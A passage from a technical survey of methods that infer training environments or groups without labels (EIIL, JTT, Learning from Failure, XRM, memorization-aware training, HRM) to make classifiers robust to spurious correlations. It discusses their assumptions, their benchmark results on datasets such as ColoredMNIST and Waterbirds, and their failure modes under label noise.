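$$\Delta\mathrm{EIC}\approx\sum_b\Big(\sum_i s_{ib}\,y_i\,q_i(1)-\sum_i s_{ib}\,y_i\,q_i(2)\Big)^2.$$

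Within each bin, the maximum comes from sending all the positive examples to one environment and all the negative ones to the other.

Because of the square, either environment can receive the positives, and the choice can differ from bin to bin. A colour model has two bins, one for red images and one for green. If environment 1 receives the red images with label 1 and the green images with label 0, the result is the split by agreement from Proposition 1. If it instead receives the images with label 1 from both bins, the result is a split by label. Both splits reach the maximum, but the second is useless because each environment contains only one class, so even a representation that maps every image to the same value violates the invariance condition.

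| Split of the pooled images | Colour right in each environment | Shape right in each environment | Sufficiency gap of the colour model | Search objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Colour agrees with label or not | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 1 | 0.44 |
| Label 1 or label 0 | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows that the sufficiency gap and the gradient penalty can disagree. Creager and colleagues argue in an appendix that a split by label also maximizes the gradient penalty, but their proof computes the penalty separately in each bin, whereas the search uses a single gradient for each environment. In the split by label, the contributions from red and green images to that gradient cancel. The penalty on the ideal colour model is therefore zero, so training IRM on that split would not discourage the use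 of colour.

The gradient search can still split the examples by label if the reference model predicts the same class for every example. All its mistakes are then examples of the other class, so separating correct predictions from incorrect ones also separates the classes.

In practice the shortcut usually avoided this. The ColoredMNIST reference model was so confident that only two bins contained examples, and the shortcut separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. The final model scored 69.0% at test, about the same as with the gradient search.

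### Why the reference model stays frozen

An obvious extension is to alternate the two stages, repeatedly choosing environments that expose the current model's weaknesses and then updating the model to remove them. Generative adversarial networks similarly train a generator and a discriminator against each other. Creager and colleagues tried alternating the stages and found no empirical benefit. They mention difficulties with optimization and a conceptual problem in making the model invariant across all the environments found along the way.

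ColoredMNIST illustrates the conceptual problem. Once the model has switched from colour to shape, its worst-case environments separate the examples that shape classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Colour is right 85% of the time in both environments and so appears invariant, and the next update would push the model back towards colour. Keeping the earlier environments does not help, because no single feature is stable across both splits. Freezing the reference model avoids the cycle because the search can then reject a feature only once, so the choice of reference model determines which feature is rejected.

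### The results of 2021

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four main datasets. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and Adult-Confounded, and worst-group accuracy for the other two.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Method with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 78.8% | not tested |
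| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

On ColoredMNIST, EIIL scored 2.9 points higher than IRM did with the original environment labels. This difference is close to the standard deviation across runs, which was 2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM. The result still fits Proposition 1, since the inferred environments contrast colour more sharply than the original ones. EIIL also scored 68.0% with a hand-coded colour classifier as its reference model, so the ERM model was an adequate substitute for that classifier.

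On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points to 78.7% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. It put most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment, so group DRO, the second stage, required the new model to perform well on images where the background doesn't match the bird. The gap to the oracle depends on which oracle is used, since Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with better tuning. EIIL also reused their settings, which had been tuned using a validation set with group labels, so the 78.7% doesn't measure its performance with no group labels at all.

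Adult-Confounded is an altered dataset of 1994 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they were recorded as Black, then resampled the records so that a person's group nearly determined the label. In both racial categories, 94% of men and 6% of women had the high-income label in the training set, and the test set reversed these rates. EIIL scored 78.8% without using the group labels. Creager and colleagues chose each method's settings from 20 evaluations on the test set, and they describe the scores as overly optimistic, though still comparable with one another.

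Inferred environments can help even without the invariance penalty, because IRM adds up the average loss of each environment and so gives more weight to each example in a small one. On ColoredMNIST, the 15% of images with misleading colours would count as much as the other 85%, so colour would be right on exactly half of the total weight and useless for prediction. In an ablation on Adult-Confounded, EIIL scored 69.2% without the penalty and 79.8% with it, while IRM with randomly assigned environments scored 17.6%. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from giving more weight to the examples that the reference model got wrong, and the penalty added about ten points.

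CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and ERM does poorly on comments that mention certain identity groups. The gradient search was slow with 269,038 training examples, so Creager and colleagues split the data directly by the reference model's errors. They chose the reference model that led to the best final worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. That model predicted the same class for every comment, so the inferred environments were just the two class labels. The improvement from 61.6% to 67.0% therefore came from balancing the classes with group DRO, and is not evidence that EIIL discovered which identity groups mattered.

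### When ERM already relies on the invariant feature

To see how much the method depends on the reference model, Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in ColoredMNIST. When a fraction $\theta_y$ of the labels is flipped, shape predicts a fraction $1-\theta_y$ of them correctly, while colour still predicts 85% correctly on the pooled training data. Colour is therefore the better predictor only when $\theta_y$ is above 0.15.

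EIIL matched or exceeded IRM when the label noise $\theta_y$ was above 0.2, as in the standard dataset, where it is 0.25. Between 0.1 and 0.2, EIIL was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 0.1, ERM did well and EIIL failed. At a noise level of 0.05, for example, shape predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and ERM learns to use it. With a reference model that uses only shape, the search puts the images whose shape agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape is then right 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, while colour is right 85% of the time in both, so the invariant learner relies on colour.

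EIIL did well at every noise level when its reference model was the hand-coded colour classifier. The result was similar in a regression experiment, where Creager and colleagues constructed reference models that put varying weight on a spurious feature. EIIL recovered the causal solution only when that weight was high.

EIIL is therefore most dangerous on problems where ordinary training would have been safe, and a user needs outside knowledge to recognize these problems. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, accepts that the method offers no "free lunch". EIIL replaces environment labels with the assumption that the reference model is not robust to the shifts of interest. Creager and colleagues suggest checking this assumption on validation data that resemble the expected shift, and choosing a reference model that performs much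 worse on them. The test is sensible, but it requires some of the information about environments that the method was meant to replace.

### Origins in fairness without demographic labels

The idea of searching for a worst-case division of the data came from research on algorithmic fairness. In that research, the divisions are demographic groups, such as those defined by race or sex, and developers often lack the group labels. The first version of the EIIL paper, from 2020, was titled *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*. Domain generalization is the problem of performing well in environments absent from training. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes the connection as treating group membership like domain membership.

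The two fields also share a formal condition. Suppose a model scores each loan applicant's probability of repayment. Group sufficiency requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every demographic group. This is the invariance condition with groups in place of environments and a score in place of a representation. When a model outputs a single score, IRM's penalty reduces violations of group sufficiency.

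Fairness researchers had already studied the case where the groups are unknown. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's scores to be accurate on every subgroup that an efficient computation can identify. Their algorithm had to enumerate the possible subgroups, but later methods instead used an auxiliary model to search for a subgroup with large errors.

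The closest forerunner of EIIL is adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), introduced in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020). ARL trains the main model together with a second model, which gives more weight to regions of the data where the main model has a high loss. On three real datasets, ARL improved results for the worst-off protected groups without using group labels. ARL tries to reduce high losses wherever they occur, whereas EIIL divides the data once and requires the relationship between the representation and the label to be the same in both parts.

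This difference matters when labels are noisy, because a mislabelled example has a high loss under any good model. A method that upweights high-loss examples may therefore give too much weight to noise, and Lahoti and colleagues report that ARL degrades in this situation. ARL scored 20.7% on ColoredMNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, and 61.3% on Adult-Confounded. EIIL was better calibrated than ARL on the Adult-Confounded test set, although its calibration still varied somewhat between demographic groups.

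Researchers have continued to link fairness and invariance. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, use an invariance principle to pursue both fairness and generalization to new domains, but they start from known training environments. Creager and colleagues warn that better generalization cannot fix every kind of unfairness. For instance, if a developer has chosen a harmful quantity to predict, predicting it equally well for everyone does not remove the harm.

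### How later work changed the method

Ahmed and colleagues (2021) kept EIIL's environments but replaced the learner that uses them, adding a penalty that compares the model's average predictions for each class across the two environments. Creager reports that this worked on an image task similar to Waterbirds, in which foregrounds and backgrounds appear in new combinations.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, found faults in the environments that EIIL infers. Their first objection is that EIIL can miss one of two spurious features. Suppose the colour of a digit and a small patch in the image both predict the label, colour is more accurate, and their errors are independent given the label. A reference model that uses only these two features follows colour whenever they disagree, so it misclassifies exactly the images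 with misleading colours. EIIL therefore separates these images from the rest, which reveals that colour is spurious. But the patch is equally accurate in both environments, so it looks invariant and the new model keeps using it.

Their second objection is that a feature can fail the invariance condition simply because the class proportions differ between environments. Suppose that a feature is right 75% of the time for each class in both environments, like shape in ColoredMNIST. If one environment has 2.87 examples of label 0 for every example of label 1, and the other has only 0.17, then when the feature indicates label 0, that label has a probability of about 90% in the first environment and about 34% in the second. Chen, Xiong and colleagues observed these class ratios when they ran EIIL on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from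 the other. Neither problem appears in ColoredMNIST, because it has one binary spurious feature and balanced classes.

Their replacement, SCILL, groups examples by the reference model's prediction rather than by whether that prediction is right. It keeps splitting the data until the prediction carries almost no information about the label within each group, then reweights the examples so that every group has the same class proportions. If the reference model predicts from colour, SCILL would separate red images from green ones.

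They tested both methods on a version of ColoredMNIST with an added patch, where a model that used only shape would score about 75%. When they chose settings by accuracy on data like the training set, EIIL with the IRM penalty scored 50.6%, the same as ERM, and SCILL scored 62.5%. When they chose settings on data from the test distribution, EIIL rose to 63.6% and SCILL to 67.5%. They also trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where word overlap is no longer a reliable cue. On HANS, ERM scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. SCILL needs a reference model that relies on spurious features, and its theoretical guarantee assumes that this model uses only those features.

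Repeating the procedure could also handle several spurious features. After the first round has removed colour, a second round could use the new model as its reference and expose the patch. Creager found an early, simple version unstable, but reports that Mishra and Liu (2022) later made repeated EIIL work. Creager compares it to boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by repeatedly correcting the errors of earlier ones. It is hard to know when to stop, because if the first round has already left a model that uses only shape, another round will expose shape.

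*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) tries to reduce the dependence on the first model. It replaces the free assignment of examples with a neural network that has one output per environment, and places each example in the environment whose output predicts it best. An extra loss term uses the invariant model, as it improves, to keep invariant features from determining the split. In the paper's experiments, the results varied less with the initial ERM model than EIIL's did. Lin and colleagues also proved that free assignment breaks identifiability.

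More recent work has also inferred environments for a different purpose. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) considers recorded trajectories of systems that change over time, where neither the environment of each trajectory nor the number of environments is known. It chooses the assignments $\hat e$ together with the model's parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$ to minimize the loss:

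$$\hat e^{*},\theta^*,\phi^*=\arg\min_{\hat e,\theta,\phi} R_{\hat e}(\theta,\phi).$$

EIIL instead searches for the environment assignments that are worst for a fixed model. Minimizing the loss favours environments whose trajectories are easy to model together, which suits a task where the model should learn the differences between environments. In classification with a spurious feature, the final model should ignore those differences.

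## Can a biased model's mistakes stand in for environment labels?

In the ideal case, EIIL's search puts the reference model's correct predictions in one environment and its errors in the other. A simpler approach skips the search and uses the errors directly. If a bird classifier has learned to recognize only backgrounds, it misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water and gets the other images right. Its mistakes are then exactly the examples where the shortcut fails, so they can be found without background labels.

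The approach works only if the training data contain examples on which the shortcut fails. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a photo collection in which every polar bear stands on snow and every samoyed on grass. A model that uses the background makes no mistakes there, so there are no errors to reveal the shortcut. The first model must also rely on the shortcut and little else. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and much of the work on these methods has gone into ensuring it.

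### Restraining the first model

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated images. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the same correlation did it no harm. They call the first kind of bias malignant and the second benign, and conclude that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. When the bias is malignant, the loss on examples that fit the shortcut drops to almost zero early in training, while the loss on the others rises at first and falls only later.

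Learning from Failure (LfF) exploits this by training two networks side by side. The first minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p_y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q=0.5$, an example whose correct label already has probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, and one at 0.1 keeps 32%. The first network therefore learns mostly from what it already finds easy. The second network, $f_D$, weights each example by how badly the first, $f_B$, does on it:

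$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

Suppose the second network still gives every correct label a probability of 0.5. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water, the two images get weights of 0.77 and 0.07.

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary ERM model, stops early, and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a new model on all the data with the same loss, repeating each example in this error set a fixed number of times.

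*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) strongly regularizes its first model and uses that model's predictions in place of the missing background labels. For a waterbird that the first model classified correctly, it picks other waterbirds that the model classified as landbirds, which are probably on land. It also picks landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds, which are probably on water. The second model learns to give the waterbirds similar representations and to move the landbirds away from them, so a shared background no longer gives two images similar representations. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within a class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a constant times the largest average distance between two groups' representations, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the groups grow.

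The error sets also include many examples where the shortcut works. In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), the Waterbirds error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The figures for the other groups imply that a little over half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. This is probably because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training data, so an early model tends to misclassify them. These extra errors were still useful, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and which images it picks from each group seems to matter little.

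### Early stopping and memorization

How useful a biased model's mistakes are depends on when its training stops. If it stops too early, the model gets nearly every training example wrong, and if it continues until the model fits them all, no mistakes remain. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when its first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Pezeshki and colleagues report that environments built from training errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the best stopping point and 68% without it.

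Finding that point requires group labels. Tuning JTT for average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered its worst-group test accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, LfF fell even further, from 78.0% to 44.1%.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical account of what goes wrong in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Each input in their model has the form $x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$. The core feature $x_y$ depends on the label. The spurious feature $x_a$ depends on an attribute that usually matches the label in training but matches it only half the time at test. A large $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature quick to learn. The last part, $\epsilon$, is random noise that differs between examples.

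The proof concerns a linear classifier trained by ERM with very weak regularization and a growing number of examples. In the limit, the classifier fits the whole training set. If the noise is negligible, it can fit the exceptions to the shortcut only by learning the core feature, so it also does well on new data. If the noise is substantial and has enough dimensions, the classifier can instead identify each exception by its own noise. It can then fit the training set without learning the core feature, and on new inputs it predicts the spurious attribute almost every time. The result is proved only for linear models, but it shows how a network can have perfect training accuracy and still rely on the shortcut.

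Held-out errors are more informative than training errors. A network may predict a training example correctly either by applying a general rule or by memorizing the example. It cannot have memorized an example it never trained on, so its prediction there must come from the general rule, and a confident mistake suggests that the rule is a shortcut.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, takes advantage of this. Pezeshki and colleagues describe AFR's first model as trained for only a few iterations, but it trains to convergence, by plain ERM, on 80% of the training data. AFR then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the other 20%, with weights

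$$\mu_i\ \propto\ \beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i).$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first model gave to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class sizes, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ above) sets how much weight errors get. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $\hat p_i=0.05$ gets about 52 times as much weight as one of the same class with $\hat p_i=0.95$. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is not far from an even split.

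On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. The model does worst on blond men, but it also does fairly badly on blond women, who are 14 times as numerous and so receive most of the added weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best balancing weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. The predictions therefore do not seem to separate the two groups well enough for any reweighting scheme based on them to work on CelebA. AFR also needs some group labels to choose its settings, though on Waterbirds five labelled examples were nearly enough.

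Learning to Split, Bao and Barzilay's method, makes the first model biased by controlling its training data. A network called the Splitter divides the data into a training part and a testing part. A second network, the Predictor, learns from the training part and is then scored on the testing part. The Splitter learns to keep the examples the Predictor got wrong in the testing part and move the rest to the training part, and a new Predictor starts the next round. Over many rounds, the training part loses most of its counterexamples to the shortcut, so the Predictor relies on the shortcut increasingly.

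Two constraints rule out trivial solutions. The training part must hold about 75% of the data, since any model fails with too few examples, and both parts must have similar class proportions. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, a standard model scored 79.4% on the testing part of a random split but 27.8% on the testing part of a learned split. Sentences with negation words were mostly contradictions in the learned training part and mostly not in the testing part. Group DRO can use the two parts as environments, and the Splitter can divide the validation set as well, so tuning needs no group labels. The repeated training is slow, however. Pezeshki and colleagues measured about 20 hours for one run on Waterbirds, compared with 10 minutes for their own method on the same hardware.

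### Cross-risk minimization

That method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks, called twins, and randomly assigns each training example to one of them. Each twin trains only on its own half of the data, so every example is new to one twin.

Holding data out is not enough by itself. An ordinary ERM model classifies about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly at test, so ordinary twins would get many of the counterexamples right and scatter them over both environments. XRM therefore makes the twins more biased as they train. At each step, the twin that did not train on an example predicts its label, and XRM replaces the current label with that prediction with probability

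$$\Big(p-\frac1K\Big)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $p$ is the probability the twin gives to its predicted class and $K$ is the number of classes. Take a waterbird on land that belongs to the first twin's half. If the second twin is 90% sure that it is a landbird, the label changes to "landbird" with probability $(0.9-0.5)\times 2=0.8$. With ten classes the same confidence would give 0.89. A twin that is only guessing has $p=1/K$ and changes nothing, which protects the labels at the start of training, when mistakes are random. If the prediction agrees with the current label, the replacement has no effect.

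After the change, the first twin trains on this image labelled as a landbird, which strengthens its reliance on the background. Its predictions on the second twin's half then become more biased, and more labels change there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". On Waterbirds, almost all the label changes were in the two smallest groups, and they levelled off as training went on, so training no longer had to stop at an exact point.

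XRM also uses the number of changed labels to choose its settings. It runs with ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and similar settings, discards runs that misclassify a whole class, and keeps the run in which the most labels differ from the originals at the last step. The reasoning is that each changed label marks a confident held-out mistake, so more changes mean the twins rely more on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this count closely tracked the worst-group accuracy of the final model.

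Finally, XRM assigns environments by the cross-mistake rule:

$$e(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if either twin misclassifies } x,\\ 0 & \text{if both classify it correctly.}\end{cases}$$

The rule also works on validation examples, since neither twin trained on them. The rule has to use the original labels, because the twins' predictions mostly match the changed ones. The PyTorch listing in the paper, as printed, passes the changed training labels to the rule, which would hide most of the mistakes. Each combination of class and inferred environment serves as a group for group DRO or a similar method. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy with these groups and 86.5% with human-labelled groups.

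Pezeshki and colleagues used composite images to test whether the twins learn only the shortcut. The top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a coat or a dress. The digit matched the clothing label in 99% of training images and in half of test images. When they blanked out the digit, the XRM model's outputs became almost constant, so it had ignored the clothing. An ERM model had used both halves. XRM also found a plausible cue, the background, in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with no recorded environments. The planes it marked as easy were mostly in blue skies and the deer on green land, while those it marked as mistakes had less typical backgrounds.

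The inferred environments need not match the recorded ones. PACS contains art, cartoons, sketches and photographs of the same kinds of object. When photographs were left out, XRM put 97% of the art images of houses in one environment and every sketch of a house in the other, but it put all the dogs in a single environment regardless of style. An invariant learner still scored 77.3% on its worst test style with XRM's two environments, close to the 77.7% it scored with the recorded styles and above the 71.6% it scored with random environments.

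### Four versions of ColoredMNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM in settings where it should fail. They built four versions of ColoredMNIST, varying which feature is invariant and which predicts the label better in the training pool. In each test set, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The last column gives the score of a rule that uses only the invariant feature.

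| Version | Invariant feature | Shape right in pool | Colour right in pool | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

XRM does well when shape is the invariant feature and badly when colour is, while ERM does the reverse. Which feature predicts better matters much less. Networks learn colour faster than shape, so XRM's twins pick it up first and the second stage learns to avoid it. XRM thus assumes that the spurious feature is the one a network learns fastest. EIIL makes the slightly different assumption that the spurious feature is the one its reference model ends up using. On InverseCMNIST, shape is the better predictor, so a fully trained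 reference model might well use shape and cause EIIL to discard it, whereas XRM still discards colour.

The individual scores are less believable than the pattern. Because ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR share a training pool, the two test scores of a method without environment labels should add up to about 0.85 to 0.95, but ERM's add up to 1.22 and XRM's to 1.28. The totals for the two inverse versions, 1.42 and 1.22, are also too high. Something other than the pool, perhaps the choice of settings, must have differed between the paired versions. An XRM model that scored 0.71 on ColoredMNIST would score only about 0.15 on MCOLOR, close to EIIL's 17.8%. The experiment therefore probably understates how badly XRM fails when its assumption is false.

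The assumption comes from Nam and colleagues' distinction between malignant and benign bias. If ERM fails, the network probably learned an easier feature instead of the intended one, and its errors are worth using. If the intended feature was the easy one, ERM was already adequate. An error-based method then does little harm if that feature predicts the label almost perfectly, because there are few errors to act on. It does harm when the feature is easy and invariant but predicts the label imperfectly, like colour in MCOLOR.

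Since the pooled data don't show which case applies, Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where the user wants the model to ignore whatever it learns fastest. That is a reasonable assumption for photographs, where backgrounds and textures are often easier to learn than objects, but users need knowledge of the problem to justify it.

### Held-out predictions without environments

Sorting examples into two environments throws away how confident the twins were. Memorization-aware training (MAT), the method that Bayat and colleagues propose, keeps this information and does without environments. It takes the held-out predictions of a trained XRM model, adjusts them for how often each prediction goes with each true label, and adds their logarithm to the new model's outputs during training:

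$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log \bar p^{\,ho}(\cdot\mid x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the new model's output and $\bar p^{\,ho}$ is the adjusted held-out prediction. Suppose the new model starts by giving both classes the same score. For a waterbird on water, where $\bar p^{\,ho}$ gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the loss is already only 0.11. For a waterbird on land, where that probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Because the background already predicts the first image's label, the new model gains little by learning backgrounds and a lot by learning what the two birds have in common.

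With no group labels at any stage, MAT matched XRM with group DRO on Waterbirds, at 88.1%. It was about one point better on CelebA and MNLI and four points worse on CivilComments. MAT is simpler than group DRO and about as accurate. It relies on the same assumption about easy features as XRM, because it gets its information from XRM's twins.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for signs of memorization in a fully trained network's predictions on its training examples. The idea is that a prediction based on a widely shared rule should survive a small disturbance to the image, while a memorized one should change easily. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed. The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds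 on water. The procedure needs two predictions per image but no early stopping or group labels.

The majority groups are so large that they still supplied 293 of the 462 flagged images. Even so, retraining with equal weight on flagged and unflagged images in each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. This result comes from one dataset and one random seed, and the choice of blurring as the disturbance may have helped. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, but leaves the broad colours of the background. Without the bird's detail, the network relies on the background, which changes its prediction mainly when the bird and background are mismatched. If the spurious cue were a fine texture, blurring might flag the wrong examples.

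### Mislabelled and hard examples

These methods cannot distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both, and both predictions disagree with the recorded label. Research on label noise uses this disagreement to find wrong labels instead. Pezeshki and colleagues point to CrossSplit, a 2023 method that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign of a wrong label and corrects the label. Bao and Barzilay note that their Splitter can also detect label noise. If mislabelled examples end up in the worst split, training for good performance on that split would force the model to memorize the wrong labels.

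This problem doesn't show up in ColoredMNIST, even though a quarter of its labels are wrong. The colours are based on the final labels, so wrong labels are no more common among the colour model's mistakes than elsewhere.

Label noise has a different effect on natural images. If 10% of Waterbirds labels flip at random, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land become "waterbirds", while about 50 of the 56 true waterbirds on land keep their label. About seven in eight land images labelled "waterbird" then show landbirds, so a method that gives these images extra weight mostly reinforces wrong labels.

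In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipping 10% of labels reduced AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.3% to 58.7%. Group DRO had group labels for the training set, but its accuracy still fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and to 52.2% at 30% noise. Inferring the groups correctly would therefore not have been enough, because group DRO also gives more weight to whatever has a high loss. KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, did better, scoring 68.9% at 30% noise.

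The same experiments also test noise that affects only the minority groups. This is realistic, since *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes subgroups that are systematically mislabelled because of limited resources or biased annotators. Such noise causes the reverse problem for error-based methods. If a waterbird on land is mislabelled "landbird", the label agrees with the background, so the biased model predicts it and the image drops out of the error set. At a noise rate of 60%, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land would keep their correct label. Neighbours help little, since most similar images are mislabelled too. KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% at 10% noise in the minority groups to 7.5% at 60%.

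POTER, the method proposed in the same work, selects examples by comparing them with a reference set instead of using their loss. The reference set contains correctly labelled validation images, drawn mainly from the minority groups. POTER compares each training image with the reference images of the same class in the feature space of a pretrained network. It then finds the smallest total distance needed to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, and gives more weight to training images that reduce this distance. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" does not resemble real waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight. POTER scored 85.3% on Waterbirds at 30% random noise and 78.3% with 60% noise in the minority groups.

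This depends on the reference set of validation images with group labels. To create those labels, someone must already know the spurious feature and have marked it on clean examples, but XRM was designed to work without that information. A user without such a set can still inspect the flagged examples. That may be enough to tell a mislabelled landbird from a real waterbird on land, but it is harder when the labels are a matter of judgement, as with toxic comments.

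## How do methods that alternate between clustering and invariant learning work?

EIIL and most error-based methods divide the data using a first model that is supposed to rely on the spurious feature. If that model relies on something else, no later step corrects the division. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, HRM, that revises the division repeatedly. HRM clusters the pooled data into environments, looks for features that are invariant across them, clusters again using only the rejected features, and repeats.

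### The invariance set and the cats-and-dogs example

The method starts from a definition of what a collection of environments $\mathcal E$ can rule out. Its invariance set contains every representation that passes the invariance test:

$$\mathcal I_{\mathcal E}=\{\Phi(X)\,:\,Y\perp \mathcal E\mid \Phi(X)\}.$$

The maximal invariant predictor is the member of this set that tells the most about the label:

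$$\Phi^*=\arg\max_{\Phi\in\mathcal I_{\mathcal E}} I(Y;\Phi),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $\Phi$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Maximizing it excludes constant representations.

Training data usually cover only some of the environments a model may meet. Fewer environments rule out fewer representations, so the invariance set of the training environments may still include some that use spurious features. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background of water or grass and the signature of its photographer, Irma or Eric.

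| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water, Irma | Grass, Eric |
| 2 | Grass, Eric | Water, Irma |
| 3 | Water, Eric | Grass, Irma |
| 4 | Grass, Irma | Water, Eric |

Suppose the recorded labels distinguish only two coarse environments. One is 90% environment 1 and 10% environment 2, and the other is 90% environment 3 and 10% environment 4. The rule "Irma means cat" is right 90% of the time in one coarse environment and 10% in the other, so comparing them shows that the signature is spurious. But the rule "water means cat" is right 90% of the time in both, so the background looks invariant. Comparing the four finer environments, where that rule's accuracy is 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%, shows that the background is spurious too.

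The example as printed needs a small correction because the animal determines the label exactly. The background therefore adds no information, and a maximal invariant predictor could ignore it even in the coarse environments. If the animal feature sometimes indicated the wrong label, as digit shape does in ColoredMNIST, the background would improve predictions in both coarse environments and the maximal invariant predictor would use it.

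Environments are most useful when the spurious features' relation to the label differs as much as possible between them, so recorded environments can be worse than ones an algorithm finds. But creating such environments requires knowing the spurious features, and finding the spurious features requires environments. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) calls this circular dependence a "fundamental paradox". HRM starts with a rough guess and then alternates between updating the environments and updating the features, since improving either may improve the other.

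### One round of HRM

The original HRM works on tables of data in which each column is either invariant or spurious. Let $\psi_i$ be the features of example $i$ that the algorithm currently treats as spurious. In the first round, it treats all the features as spurious.

The clustering step assumes that the label depends on these features in $K$ different ways. Cluster $j$ has its own regression $f_{\Theta_j}$, which predicts the label with Gaussian errors of variance $\sigma^2$:

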